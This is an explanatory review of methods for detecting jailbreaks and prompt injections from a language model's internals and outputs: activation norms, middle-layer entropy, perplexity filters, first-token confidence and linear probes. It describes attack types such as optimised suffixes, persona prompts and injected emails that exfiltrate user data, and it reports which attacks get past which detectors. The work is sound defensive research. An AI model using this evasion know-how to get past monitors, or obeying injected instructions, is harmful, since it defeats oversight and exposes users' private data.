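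The median loss was only slightly higher than the original's, so a very small number of tokens must have had enormous losses. The paper suggests that the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Without a final normalisation layer, the scores grow in proportion to the activation's length, so a very long activation pointing towards the wrong token would make the model overconfident in that token. In the original model, normalisation would keep that length from affecting the output, but a monitor could still measure it before normalisation.

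This is only a possible explanation, and the three smaller GPT-2 models without normalisation didn't fail this way. Their average losses on the full collection were 0.04 to 0.22 higher than those of the best version of each model that kept its normalisation. The retraining had also pushed the models towards even norms, using only text without the strange characters, so the failure may not reflect how an unmodified model responds to those characters.

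## Norms measured on jailbreak prompts

Only one study appears to have published activation norms for both jailbreaks and benign prompts, and the norms looked similar on average. No study seems to report how many jailbreaks or prompt injections a monitor would catch from activation norms alone. Several papers measure something close to a norm, and their results help show what a proper test would need.

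### The averaged maps

Kadali and Papalexakis examined eight open models. Three were base models (GPT-J-6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), which are trained only to predict text. Three were relatives of these, trained to follow instructions. The other two were an "abliterated" Llama, modified to remove its refusal behaviour, and Mamba-2.8B, which has no attention blocks. The prompts came from a public dataset of labelled jailbreaks and benign prompts.

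For each group of N prompts, they averaged the L2 norm at every token position t and layer ℓ and took the logarithm (with a tiny constant added to avoid log 0):

map(t, ℓ) = log( (1/N) · Σₙ ‖h(n, t, ℓ)‖ )

One heatmap shows benign prompts, another shows jailbreaks, and a third shows the difference between them. The published heatmaps cover the instruction-tuned models. Kadali and Papalexakis describe the two groups as "broadly similar", especially in Llama and Mistral, with small differences at particular layers. They conclude that jailbreaks subtly change otherwise normal processing rather than disrupting activations as a whole.

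A small average difference in norm could still be enough to detect jailbreaks if norms vary little from prompt to prompt. Suppose jailbreaks have norms 2% higher on average at some layer, and norms in both groups follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1%, the AUROC is 0.92. If it is 10%, the AUROC is 0.56. The heatmaps show only averages, so they can't establish whether norms would detect jailbreaks.

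Some of the small differences may also come from prompt length. Kadali and Papalexakis describe their token length as padded, which means short prompts get filler tokens at one end to make them as long as the others. The formula averages over every prompt in the group, including any filler. Suppose real tokens have a norm of 100 and filler tokens 60, and that by position 200 the real text has ended in 90% of benign prompts but only 30% of jailbreaks. The averages at that position are then 64 and 88, even though real tokens have the same norm in both groups. This is a realistic concern because persona prompts are often long.

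Another problem is that the average is taken before the logarithm, so a few newlines or full stops with massive activations can dominate the average. If the filler comes at the start of the prompt, the huge first-token norms also appear at different positions in prompts of different lengths.

The strong detection results in the same paper come from a classifier that doesn't use norms. Kadali and Papalexakis stack the full activations of all the prompts at one layer into a three-way table, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for the entries of the activation. They approximate the table as a sum of 20 simple patterns. Each prompt gets 20 numbers, one for how much of each pattern it contains, and a small classifier uses these to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. The classifier had high F1 scores in all eight models. The patterns depend on which entries of an activation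 are large, so they depend on its direction. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025), an earlier study by the same pair, used the same approach on 240 prompts for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2.

### Entropy at the middle layers

If activation length reflects uncertainty, a more direct measure of uncertainty might detect jailbreaks too. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Intermediate Layers Know* using the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last, multiplying its activation by the unembedding matrix to get a rough next-token prediction.

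They recorded the entropy of this prediction after each token of a prompt at eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B. Some of their scores summarise the entropy's level, such as its mean or maximum, and others measure its trend across the prompt. One trend score, Kendall's τ, is the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. For entropies of 6, 5, 5.5 and 3, five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so τ is −0.67. Another, the monotonicity score, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the score in this example is two thirds.

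The harmful prompts came from three benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT), and the benign ones came from UltraChat (a set of ordinary assistant conversations) and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. The AUROCs below are averages over the six pairings of a harmful set with a benign one, at about 69% of each model's depth unless stated otherwise.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
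|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Mean entropy, last layer tested | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
| Mean entropy of the first three tokens | 0.773 | 0.920 | 0.819 |

Nikolenko and colleagues' conclusion that the trend matters more than the level holds for mean entropy at the middle layer of Llama and Gemma, but not in general. In Gemma the maximum did better than either trend score, and at the last layer of Llama and Qwen3 the mean did nearly as well as the best trend score at the middle layer. No figure is below 0.5 in their layer-by-layer results, which supply the level scores in the table. That suggests they chose the direction of each score after seeing the results, which would make the weak scores look better than they are.

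The direction of the trend also depends on the model. Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen3 but rising entropy in Gemma. A monitor would therefore need labelled examples to determine the direction for each model, which would remove one of the main advantages of a simple score.

#### What the scores respond to

Most of these harmful prompts are plain requests for something dangerous, with no manipulative wording, so they are not jailbreaks in the sense used here. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the models complied. WildJailbreak's harmless part includes innocent requests written in jailbreak style, so in some pairings the manipulative wording may even have been in the benign prompts.

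On its own, the mean entropy of the first three tokens had an AUROC of 0.920 in Qwen3, which is suspicious because three tokens are rarely enough to express a harmful request. The most likely explanation is that benchmark prompts tend to begin in similar ways, for instance with a command such as "Write a".

Prompt length could also produce a trend. A model is often less certain near the start of a text, where it has little context. If entropy falls at every step of a ten-token prompt, τ is −1. If entropy falls over the first ten tokens of a 100-token prompt and then fluctuates at random below those first ten values, τ is only about −0.19. Short requests would then look harmful next to longer benign prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy but leave a comparison with a length-only score to future work.

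Nikolenko and colleagues' own control experiment supports this. They replaced the benign prompts with ones from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests, such as a request for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. The average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 in Llama, 0.347 in Qwen3 and 0.436 in Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. They conclude that monotonicity captures how a prompt is put together, not whether its meaning is harmful.

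#### Whether activation length plays a part

The logit lens normally applies the model's final normalisation layer before the unembedding. The paper's formula leaves this step out and multiplies the raw activation by the unembedding matrix. If the experiments followed the formula, the activation's norm would affect the entropy directly.

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, doubling the activation's length cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 (in natural-log units). A prompt whose activations get steadily longer could therefore show falling entropy even if their directions implied constant uncertainty. Some of the entropy trend that Nikolenko and colleagues measured might come from rising or falling norms, which would make it the first indirect evidence that norms separate these prompts. Recomputing the entropies with every activation scaled to the same length would show whether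 length contributes, since unchanged AUROCs would mean that it plays no part.

### Detectors that come close to a norm

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the closest existing procedure to a norm monitor. Their method, LCF, reads only the last token of the prompt. It subtracts the activation at each layer from the activation at the next layer to get the change δ, and scores that change by

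s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry of δ over 200 clean prompts. LCF then puts all the layers' scores on a common scale and combines them into one number, accounting for correlations between layers. It flags a prompt if that number is above a threshold meant to pass 90% of clean prompts.

The tests covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. LCF caught 92–100% of "DAN" prompts, which tell the model to play a character that can "do anything now", and 62–100% of softer role-play prompts. It caught 65.5% of prompts with optimised suffixes on Llama-3-8B and up to 99% on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The false positive rate in the jailbreak tests was 13–22%, above the intended 10%.

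The method also caught every text instruction hidden in an email or a coding question, but on Llama-3 it caught only 43% of malicious code snippets hidden in coding questions. The false positive rate there was 13–19%. Min and colleagues checked whether the length of the added text alone raised the score. In every model and setting, pairs with more added text tended to have smaller increases in score, so length can't explain those detections.

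These are good results, but they don't show that norms work. LCF takes a norm only after subtracting an average vector and rescaling each entry, so the score depends on direction. Suppose the average change between two layers is (10, 0), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The changes (10, 0) and (0, 10) have the same norm, but LCF gives the first a score of 0 and the second about 100. In their work on backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model), Min and colleagues also compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3, including norms. The layer-to-layer change separated the groups best.

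They found that the jailbreak signal was concentrated in roughly the first six layers and attributed it to unusual token patterns. LCF also flagged 27% of harmful requests with no jailbreak wording on Llama-3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. This could mean that the larger model separates harmful content better, or that these requests differ in format from the clean prompts. The choice of clean prompts does matter, because a reference set of general instructions didn't work for emails or code.

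#### Counting active neurons

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector whose "Lite" version discards nearly as much information as a norm does. For the last token of a prompt, it counts how many entries in a block's output exceed a small threshold, such as 0.2, ignoring which entries they are. Using half of the 64 blocks in a 32-layer Llama gives 32 counts, and a small neural network learns to classify prompts from these alone.

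On Llama 3.1 8B, this version correctly classified 98% of normal prompts. It detected all the attacks with optimised suffixes, 91% of a mixed collection of jailbreaks and 88% of attacks from COLD-Attack, a search method that keeps the text fluent. With a quarter of the blocks, accuracy on normal prompts fell to 91% and detection of COLD-Attack to 76%.

Counting the entries above a threshold partly measures the norm. If a block's output entries follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of them exceed 0.2. Doubling every entry doubles the norm and raises that share to 16%. In the image experiments by Park and colleagues, the number of active neurons also carried most of the useful information. The results from Zhou and colleagues are therefore the best reason to think that a crude measure of activation size could detect jailbreaks, including the suffix attacks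 missing from Kadali and Papalexakis's data.

But the classifier's 400 training attacks came from the same families as the test attacks, and its 400 normal training prompts all came from one set of ordinary instructions. The counts may therefore have separated long or oddly formatted prompts from short, tidy ones.

#### Norms of other quantities

Some detectors use the norm of the difference between two models' activations. *Watch the Weights* (2025) includes a baseline that runs a prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning and measures the distance between the two middle-layer activations. It flags prompts whose distance is above the 98th percentile for 5,000 ordinary prompts. According to the paper, the main weakness is that this norm can't distinguish between causes of a large difference. For example, safety training and a planted backdoor both change a model's activations.

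*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then compares the two models' activations on new prompts. It measures the difference with both a norm and a cosine score, which ignores magnitude. The cosine score separated the groups more sharply.

*Gradient Cuff* (2024) detects jailbreaks using the norm of a gradient rather than of an activation. This norm measures how sharply a "refusal loss", based on the model's tendency to refuse, changes when the prompt changes slightly. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the detection threshold was 429, and the gradient norm at the lowest percentile reported for suffix attacks was 862. Suffixes optimised to evade the detector lowered that figure only to 693. These results don't carry over to a monitor that measures activation norms, because a gradient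 norm can be large when the activation norm is ordinary.

### A norm monitor, step by step

A better norm monitor than a plain average is easy to build from the findings so far. It needs a few thousand benign prompts from the service it will protect, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on the benign prompts and record the norm of every token at several layers. Leave out the first token and any other opening tokens that are the same in every prompt.
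2. Take the logarithm of each norm. A token that is 10% longer than usual then differs by the same amount at every layer, however large the typical norm is there.
3. For each layer and position, compute the mean and standard deviation of the log norms. Few prompts reach position 900, so later positions have to share a band, such as 801 to 1,000.
4. For a new prompt, subtract the mean from each log norm and divide by the standard deviation. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which that token is longer or shorter than usual.
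5. Use the largest z as the prompt's score, ignoring the sign, because unfamiliar inputs may have either longer or shorter activations.
6. Run the monitor on benign prompts that played no part in steps 1 to 3, and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of them.

Suppose a five-token prompt ends in a stray symbol. In the invented example below, the log norms have a standard deviation of 0.05 at layer 10 and 0.04 at layer 20.

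| Token | Layer 10: norm | Typical | z | Layer 20: norm | Typical | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | left out | – | 3,120 | left out | – |
| 2 | 52 | 50 | 0.8 | 98 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 49 | 50 | −0.4 | 103 | 101 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 53 | 51 | 0.8 | 100 | 102 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 43 | 51 | −3.4 | 92 | 102 | −2.6 |

For the fifth token at layer 10, z is (log 43 − log 51) / 0.05, or −3.4, so the prompt's score is 3.4. If 99% of benign prompts of this length score below 3.1, the monitor flags the prompt. The symbol lowers the plain average norm over all five tokens at layer 10 only from 661 to 659, so a monitor using that average would miss it.

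Taking the largest deviation makes the result depend on prompt length again, because a long prompt has more chances to contain an extreme value. If the z values were independent and followed a normal distribution, only about 1 in 16,000 would exceed 4 in either direction. The five-token prompt has eight values and would almost never reach 4 by chance. A 1,000-token prompt in a 36-layer model has about 36,000 values, and roughly 90% of such prompts would have at least one beyond 4. Real values at neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, which reduces the effect, but the threshold still has to depend on length.

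The largest deviation is also the wrong score for some attacks. It suits a short instruction hidden in a long document, but a fluent role-play prompt might raise every token's activation norm slightly, say by half a standard deviation, without producing any extreme values. The average z-score would detect this shift, since its standard error over 400 independent tokens is only 0.05. A service could compute both scores from the same norms and set a separate threshold for each.

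### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared norm alone, direction alone and the two together on the same jailbreaks. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) is the nearest attempt. It detects harmful prompts from the angle between the last token's activation and the main direction in which 200 safe prompts vary, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 in six small Qwen models.

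One baseline in the paper's plots is labeled "L2-norm", but it measures the distance from the average safe activation, which depends on direction as well as length. This baseline did nearly as well as the angle in two of the six models. Harmful prompts were farther from the safe average than safe prompts at some layers and closer to it at others.

These harmful prompts were plain requests from AdvBench, and their angles varied far less than those of safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely reason is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow template.

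The comparison would train three classifiers, one on the log norms alone, one on the directions alone, and one on both. All three would use the same training prompts, tokens and layers. Because the norm classifier has far fewer inputs than the other two, the comparison should also include a direction score of similar size, such as one angle per layer. It should also include a version of each score whose threshold is set using only benign prompts, as in the norm monitor above.

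WildJailbreak is a good starting point because it includes both harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and adversarial wording. If norms separate adversarial from plain wording equally well in harmful and harmless requests, they track style. They may track something more useful than style if they separate harmful from harmless requests within the adversarial group.

Tests of suffix attacks need their own controls, such as a harmless request followed by random tokens and a harmless request followed by a suffix that the same search optimised for a harmless reply. Tests of hidden instructions need pairs of documents, one with the instruction and one with harmless text of the same length in its place.

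Each attack should be compared with a benign prompt that has nearly the same number of tokens and the same chat format. Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis*, partly controlled for length when testing a classifier trained on full activations. They kept only prompts within a shared range of lengths, such as 100 to 1,200 in their broadest dataset, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%. But a shared range isn't enough, because attacks may cluster near 1,200 and benign prompts near 100.

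Kawasaki and colleagues also found that, on Llama 2 7B, a classifier using only the embeddings, before the first layer, did as well as those using later activations. Average accuracy fell to 82.5% on WildJailbreak, where attacks and benign prompts both use role-play. When they left persuasion attacks out of the training data, the classifier missed 83% of those attacks. The comparison of norms should therefore include scores based on length alone and on embeddings alone, and should test on attack families absent from training. Otherwise, it may only show that a classifier can recognise which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports this shortcut in classifiers trained on activations.

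One of the image experiments showed that direction can already contain much of the information in the norm. Jailbreak experiments should therefore test whether adding norms to direction catches more attacks at the same false positive rate. If norms detect attacks but add nothing to direction, they could still be useful for screening that takes little compute, but if they do no better than prompt length, a service could count tokens instead.

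The experiment needs many more benign prompts than most of these studies used. At a 1% false positive rate, 200 benign prompts should produce two false alarms, give or take 1.4, which is too imprecise to set a threshold. 10,000 prompts should produce 100, give or take 10. Min and colleagues used 200 and attribute their excess false alarms to the small sample. The experiment takes little compute, since each prompt needs only one pass through an open model and all three classifiers can use the same stored activations.

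## Perplexity and output confidence as alternatives

A norm monitor should be compared with detectors that a service can build from a model's output probabilities. Perplexity filters use the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, and some newer detectors use the model's confidence in the first token of its reply. Researchers have published jailbreak detection rates for both methods, but not for norms.

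### How a perplexity filter works

A plain perplexity filter averages the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in a prompt, and this average can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 180 fluent tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, followed by a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 8,000. The perplexity is

exp( (180 · log 20 + 20 · log 8,000) / 200 ) ≈ 36

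A prompt might have a perplexity of 36 with an adversarial suffix and 20 without it. If the same suffix followed a request of only 20 tokens, the perplexity would be 400. A filter can't treat 36 as suspicious, because short ordinary sentences often have higher perplexity. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2.

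A windowed filter cuts the prompt into short windows and flags it if the perplexity of any window is above a threshold. A ten-token window from inside the suffix has a perplexity of 8,000, however long the rest of the prompt is. But a five-token suffix fills at most half of a ten-token window, and five fluent tokens in the other half bring the perplexity down to 400. The perplexity of ordinary text also varies more over ten tokens than over 200, since one name or web address can fill most of a window, so the threshold has to be higher for windows than for whole prompts. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* instead evaluates individual tokens, using how well the model predicted each one.

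A service can score prompts with a small, cheap model instead of the one that answers them. Each scoring model needs its own threshold, because perplexities from different models aren't comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out. A small model may also give less reliable scores on unusual text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, did worse on non-English and deliberately altered text with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, a larger model with more varied training data.

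### The 2023 results on unreadable suffixes

Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so all of these harmful requests passed when they had no suffix. They then added optimised suffixes to the requests and tested five chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. At most 1% of the attacks passed the filter.

Both filters also raised many false alarms. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With Guanaco as the scoring model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to refuse so many harmless requests and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

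They also tested attackers who know about the filter and penalize perplexity when searching for a suffix. With a modest penalty, almost all the attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and a 20-token suffix worked little better than no suffix. With the same penalty, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time before any filtering, compared with 32% for 20-token ones, and 32% of the ten-token suffixes passed the windowed filter.

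Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 attack prompts with optimised suffixes and roughly 175,000 benign prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200, excluding prompts that still had the search's placeholder of 20 exclamation marks. But some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were typical of single words and short phrases, especially when they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English.

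The best threshold for separating the two groups was almost exactly 1,000. One typo can push a sentence over it. "This film is goodd" has a GPT-2 perplexity of 1,045.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by using prompt length as well as perplexity. Suffix attacks are fairly long because they contain a full request plus the suffix, whereas many of the benign prompts with very high perplexity were only a few words. A small classifier that used both numbers raised the F2 score, which gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms, from 87.2% to 94.2%. It caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by hand, whose perplexity was similar to that of normal text.

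### Readable attacks since then

Google DeepMind found the same divide on much larger models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in emails that told Gemini to send the user's private data, such as a passport number, to an attacker. Some attacks ended in strings of random tokens, while others were in plain language. The filter scored only the retrieved email, which kept the user's own text out of the average.

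On Gemini 1.5, the filter caught 68% to 90% of the emails with random tokens, at false positive rates of 1% or less on a set of benign emails. A window of 20 tokens gave the best results. The filter did poorly on instructions in plain language. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause many false positives, though they didn't measure how many.

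The attacks that the filter can catch may also be losing importance. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of injected instructions, and new attacks with random tokens then succeeded in 4.2% of cases in one test and none in another, down from 74.8% and 98.6% on Gemini 2.0. Plain-language attacks from TAP, which uses a language model to write and refine attacks, still succeeded in 53.6% and 94.6% of cases. A filter for gibberish would therefore add little protection to such a model.

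More recent papers mostly include perplexity as a baseline for their own detectors, and it does badly. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) chose a threshold that flagged at most 0.1% of benign prompts in their validation data. On the test set, the perplexity filter missed 99% of text jailbreaks and 67% of text prompt injections, and it flagged 33% of benign text. It was therefore no better than guessing at telling injections from benign text. The rise in false alarms from at most 0.1% to 33% also shows that a threshold chosen on one set of benign text can fail on another. GPT-4.1-Mini, asked to judge the same prompts, missed 7% of the jailbreaks and 1% of the injections, with almost no false alarms.

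*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) tested a perplexity filter on eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The filter's F1 score, averaged over five datasets, was between 23 and 37 out of 100, depending on the model. Asking the same models directly whether a prompt was harmful gave F1 scores between 83 and 87. The comparison is somewhat unfair to perplexity because the filter used the same threshold of 50 for every model, and four of the five datasets test for harmful content rather than for attacks. A plain question about making a nerve agent is easy to read, so there is no reason for its perplexity to be high.

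### Confidence in the first token

Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the prompt. A service can instead look at what the model predicts next, when it is about to reply. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, observed that chat models are often less sure of the first token of their reply to a jailbreak than to a benign prompt. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), works as follows:

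1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt.
2. Run the model as usual and take its scores for the first token of the reply.
3. Divide the scores by a number called the temperature, then apply the softmax function.
4. Flag the prompt if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Dividing the scores by a temperature can change which of two prompts looks more confident. In an example from the paper, the model assigns three possible tokens scores of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 for another. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second prompt looks more confident. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.62 and 0.58, because the second prompt has two close competitors, which now receive a larger share of the probability. Dividing the scores by 2 is the same operation as halving the length of the score vector in the image classifiers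 discussed earlier, but here the designer chooses the factor. Chen and colleagues chose it using labelled examples.

FJD adds almost no time, since the model has to predict the first token anyway. A batch of prompts that took 394 seconds without detection took 396 with FJD and 412 with a perplexity filter.

The table gives AUROCs for two models from 2023. AutoDAN evolves fluent jailbreaks by recombining and altering existing ones, and PAIR uses another language model to write them. Cipher prompts teach the model a code through examples and then make the request in it. "Confidence alone" is FJD without the added instruction.

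| Attack | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Confidence alone | FJD | Vicuna 7B: perplexity | Confidence alone | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| AutoDAN | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Hand-written personas and commands | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| PAIR | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Cipher | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

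FJD did better than perplexity on every kind of attack except optimised suffixes, which perplexity detected better on Vicuna. It also remained effective on some newer models. In Yang and colleagues' test, it had an average F1 score of 66 to 77, at least 28 points above perplexity on every model, although most of that test was about harmful content. But an attacker with full access can defeat FJD. When Chen and colleagues optimised suffixes against both Vicuna and the detector, the AUROC fell to 0.48. FJD still detected suffixes they optimised on other models, with AUROCs of about 0.9.

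#### Why jailbreaks might lower confidence

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The jailbreak may draw most of the model's attention away from other instructions and disturb its processing. In Vicuna, the added instruction did contribute less to the first token when the prompt was a jailbreak. A safety-trained model may also keep some tendency to refuse even when a jailbreak succeeds, which would split its probability between starting an answer and starting a refusal. Finally, jailbreaks may be out-of-distribution, which would make later predictions less reliable.

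The Vicuna results show that jailbreaks don't always lower confidence. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the model was nearly always more confident after an optimised suffix than after a benign prompt. That makes sense, because the search selects suffixes that make the model likely to begin with a particular agreeable phrase, while a benign prompt often allows many reasonable first words. Llama 2 may have behaved differently because it was split between answering and refusing, since its developers trained it much more heavily to refuse than Vicuna's did. If so, low confidence is a sign that safety training is still pushing the model towards refusal, and the signal would be weakest when a jailbreak has worked completely.

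The added instruction mattered most on Vicuna, where it raised the AUROC for AutoDAN from 0.16 to 0.79 before any temperature scaling. Chen and colleagues attribute this to confidence rising more on benign prompts than on jailbreaks. As with the entropy scores from middle layers, whether jailbreaks get higher or lower simple confidence scores than benign prompts therefore depends on the model.

#### Comparing two possible replies

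Yang and colleagues' own method avoids part of this ambiguity by measuring the model's confidence in particular openings to its response. It calculates a harmfulness score by taking the average log-probability of openings that refuse, such as "I'm sorry", and subtracting that of openings that agree. If the refusals average −1 and the agreements −3, the score is 2. The method's average F1 score ranged from 79 to 86 across the eight models. It added only 3 to 15 milliseconds per prompt because the model could reuse its stored computation for the prompt.

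Even here, the choice of wording can reverse the result. With hand-written openings, the AUROC was 0.91 on Qwen2.5-72B but 0.30 on Qwen3-8B. An automated search for better openings raised the Qwen3-8B figure to 0.84. The search used a few dozen labelled prompts, so, like FJD, it gives up the norm score's advantage of needing only benign examples. The score also depends on the model still leaning towards refusal, which a jailbreak is designed to prevent.

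### When perplexity points the wrong way

The perplexity figures for Cipher and PAIR are far below 0.5, so most of these jailbreaks were easier to predict than the benign prompts. Cipher prompts have a fixed format with several examples, which makes much of their text predictable. A filter that flags high perplexity will pass nearly all of them.

The average AUROC of 0.53 for hand-written attacks is similarly misleading. It covers 13 prompt templates, and on Llama 2 7B the AUROC for single templates ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. Perplexity separated some templates from benign prompts almost perfectly, but some of these had higher perplexity than the benign prompts and others had lower. A filter that flagged both very high and very low values would catch more of these attacks, but would also flag harmless boilerplate such as standard forms and contracts.

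High perplexity always means that the text was hard for the scoring model to predict, but not every jailbreak is hard to predict. Norms are more ambiguous because jailbreaks also vary in whether they produce a large norm, and the meaning of a large norm depends on the model and the token's position.

Perplexity is therefore the better tool for finding unfamiliar text. It also needs only token probabilities, which a service can get from a separate small model, while a norm monitor needs access to a model's internal activations. The remaining argument for norms is that they might contain information that perplexity misses.

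### What a norm could add

Norms can't simply duplicate perplexity, because the model computes a token's activation before it sees the next token. After "Thank you very", a model may be almost certain that the next word is "much". If the next word is "imaging" instead, perplexity rises, but the activation at "very" stays the same. Only the activations from "imaging" onwards can differ. A norm that tracks the model's uncertainty would therefore not be unusual at "very", even though the model's prediction there was badly wrong.

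This difference could make norms a useful addition or just a noisier signal. Alon and Kamfonas added prompt length to perplexity and measured the gain, which is a good model for testing norms. Such a test should start with both perplexity and length, since they take almost no extra compute, and check whether adding the norm catches more attacks at the same false positive rate.

A high AUROC for norms alone wouldn't show that they add information beyond perplexity. Suppose norms separate suffix attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.90, but the attacks have a perplexity of around 1,000 and the benign prompts around 30. The norms may only reflect the strange wording. To check, a researcher could pair each attack with a benign prompt of nearly the same perplexity and length. If the AUROC within these pairs fell to 0.52, the norms would add almost nothing. If it fell only to 0.75, the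 norms would contain separate information, though that information could still come from another difference between the groups, such as topic or format.

Detection has the most room to improve on fluent jailbreaks, because perplexity can't distinguish many of them from ordinary prompts. But the theory gives no reason to expect unusual norms on fluent text, and Kadali and Papalexakis found little difference on average.

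Norms may have a better chance of reducing perplexity's false alarms. Code and mathematical notation can be hard to predict, but they are common in training data, whereas an optimised suffix resembles almost nothing in it. If norms reflect how often the model trained on similar text, code should have typical norms and suffixes should have low ones, even when their perplexities are equal. A monitor could then flag prompts with high perplexity and use their norms to clear the harmless ones.

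To test this, researchers could collect benign prompts that a perplexity filter wrongly flags, including code, formulas, typos and text in rare languages, and compare their norms with those of suffix attacks of the same perplexity and length. Text in rare languages would be the hardest case because it is rare in training data, so the same theory predicts low norms for it too.

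## Monitors that read direction: probes and distances

Most recent jailbreak monitors that read activations use the whole vector, so they can respond to its direction as well as its length. Google runs such monitors on its Gemini models, and Anthropic has tested one on live traffic. A norm score should be judged against these monitors, some of which may already use the norm.

### Length inside a probe's score

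For a single activation h, a linear probe's score w·h is the product of two norms and the cosine of an angle:

w·h = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the activation and the weights. For example, probe weights (1, 2, 2) have norm 3, and the activation (2, 3, 6) has norm 7. The score is 2 + 6 + 12 = 20. The product of the norms is 21, so cos θ is 20/21, or about 0.95, and θ is about 18 degrees.

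Suppose one prompt's last activation is (2, 3, 6) and another's is (4, 6, 12). Both make the same angle with the weights, but the first scores 20 and the second scores 40. With a threshold of 30, the probe flags only the second prompt, and only because its activation is longer. If the designer scales every activation to length 1 before scoring, both prompts score 2.86, so the probe flags both or neither.

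An activation's norm also determines how closely its direction has to match the weights for this probe to flag it. An activation of norm 7 can't score above 21 in any direction, so the probe will never flag it. One of norm 14 passes the threshold if it lies within 44 degrees of the weights, and one of norm 20 if it lies within 60 degrees.

When a probe scores a single activation against a threshold of zero, only the sign of cos θ matters, and the activation's length has no effect. When the probe averages scores over tokens, longer activations count for more. Suppose the probe's weight vector has norm 3, one token's activation has norm 90 and a cosine of −0.1, and another's has norm 10 and a cosine of 0.8. Their scores are −27 and 24, which average to −1.5. If both activations are scaled to unit length, the scores become −0.3 and 2.4, and the average is 1.05, which is on the other side of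 the threshold.

The first token's huge activation can make a probe's average score depend on prompt length, just as it does with an average norm. An activation with norm 3,000 scores 90 even if its cosine with the probe direction is only 0.01.

A linear probe can't compute the norm exactly, since reversing an activation changes the sign of the probe's score but not the norm. But it can approximate the norm if most activations at a layer point in roughly the same direction, because weights along that direction give a score nearly proportional to the norm. Training can produce such weights if the jailbreaks in the training data happen to have activations with larger norms. Normalising the activations first, as Alfano and colleagues do, mostly prevents this.

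### Probes on Gemini and Claude

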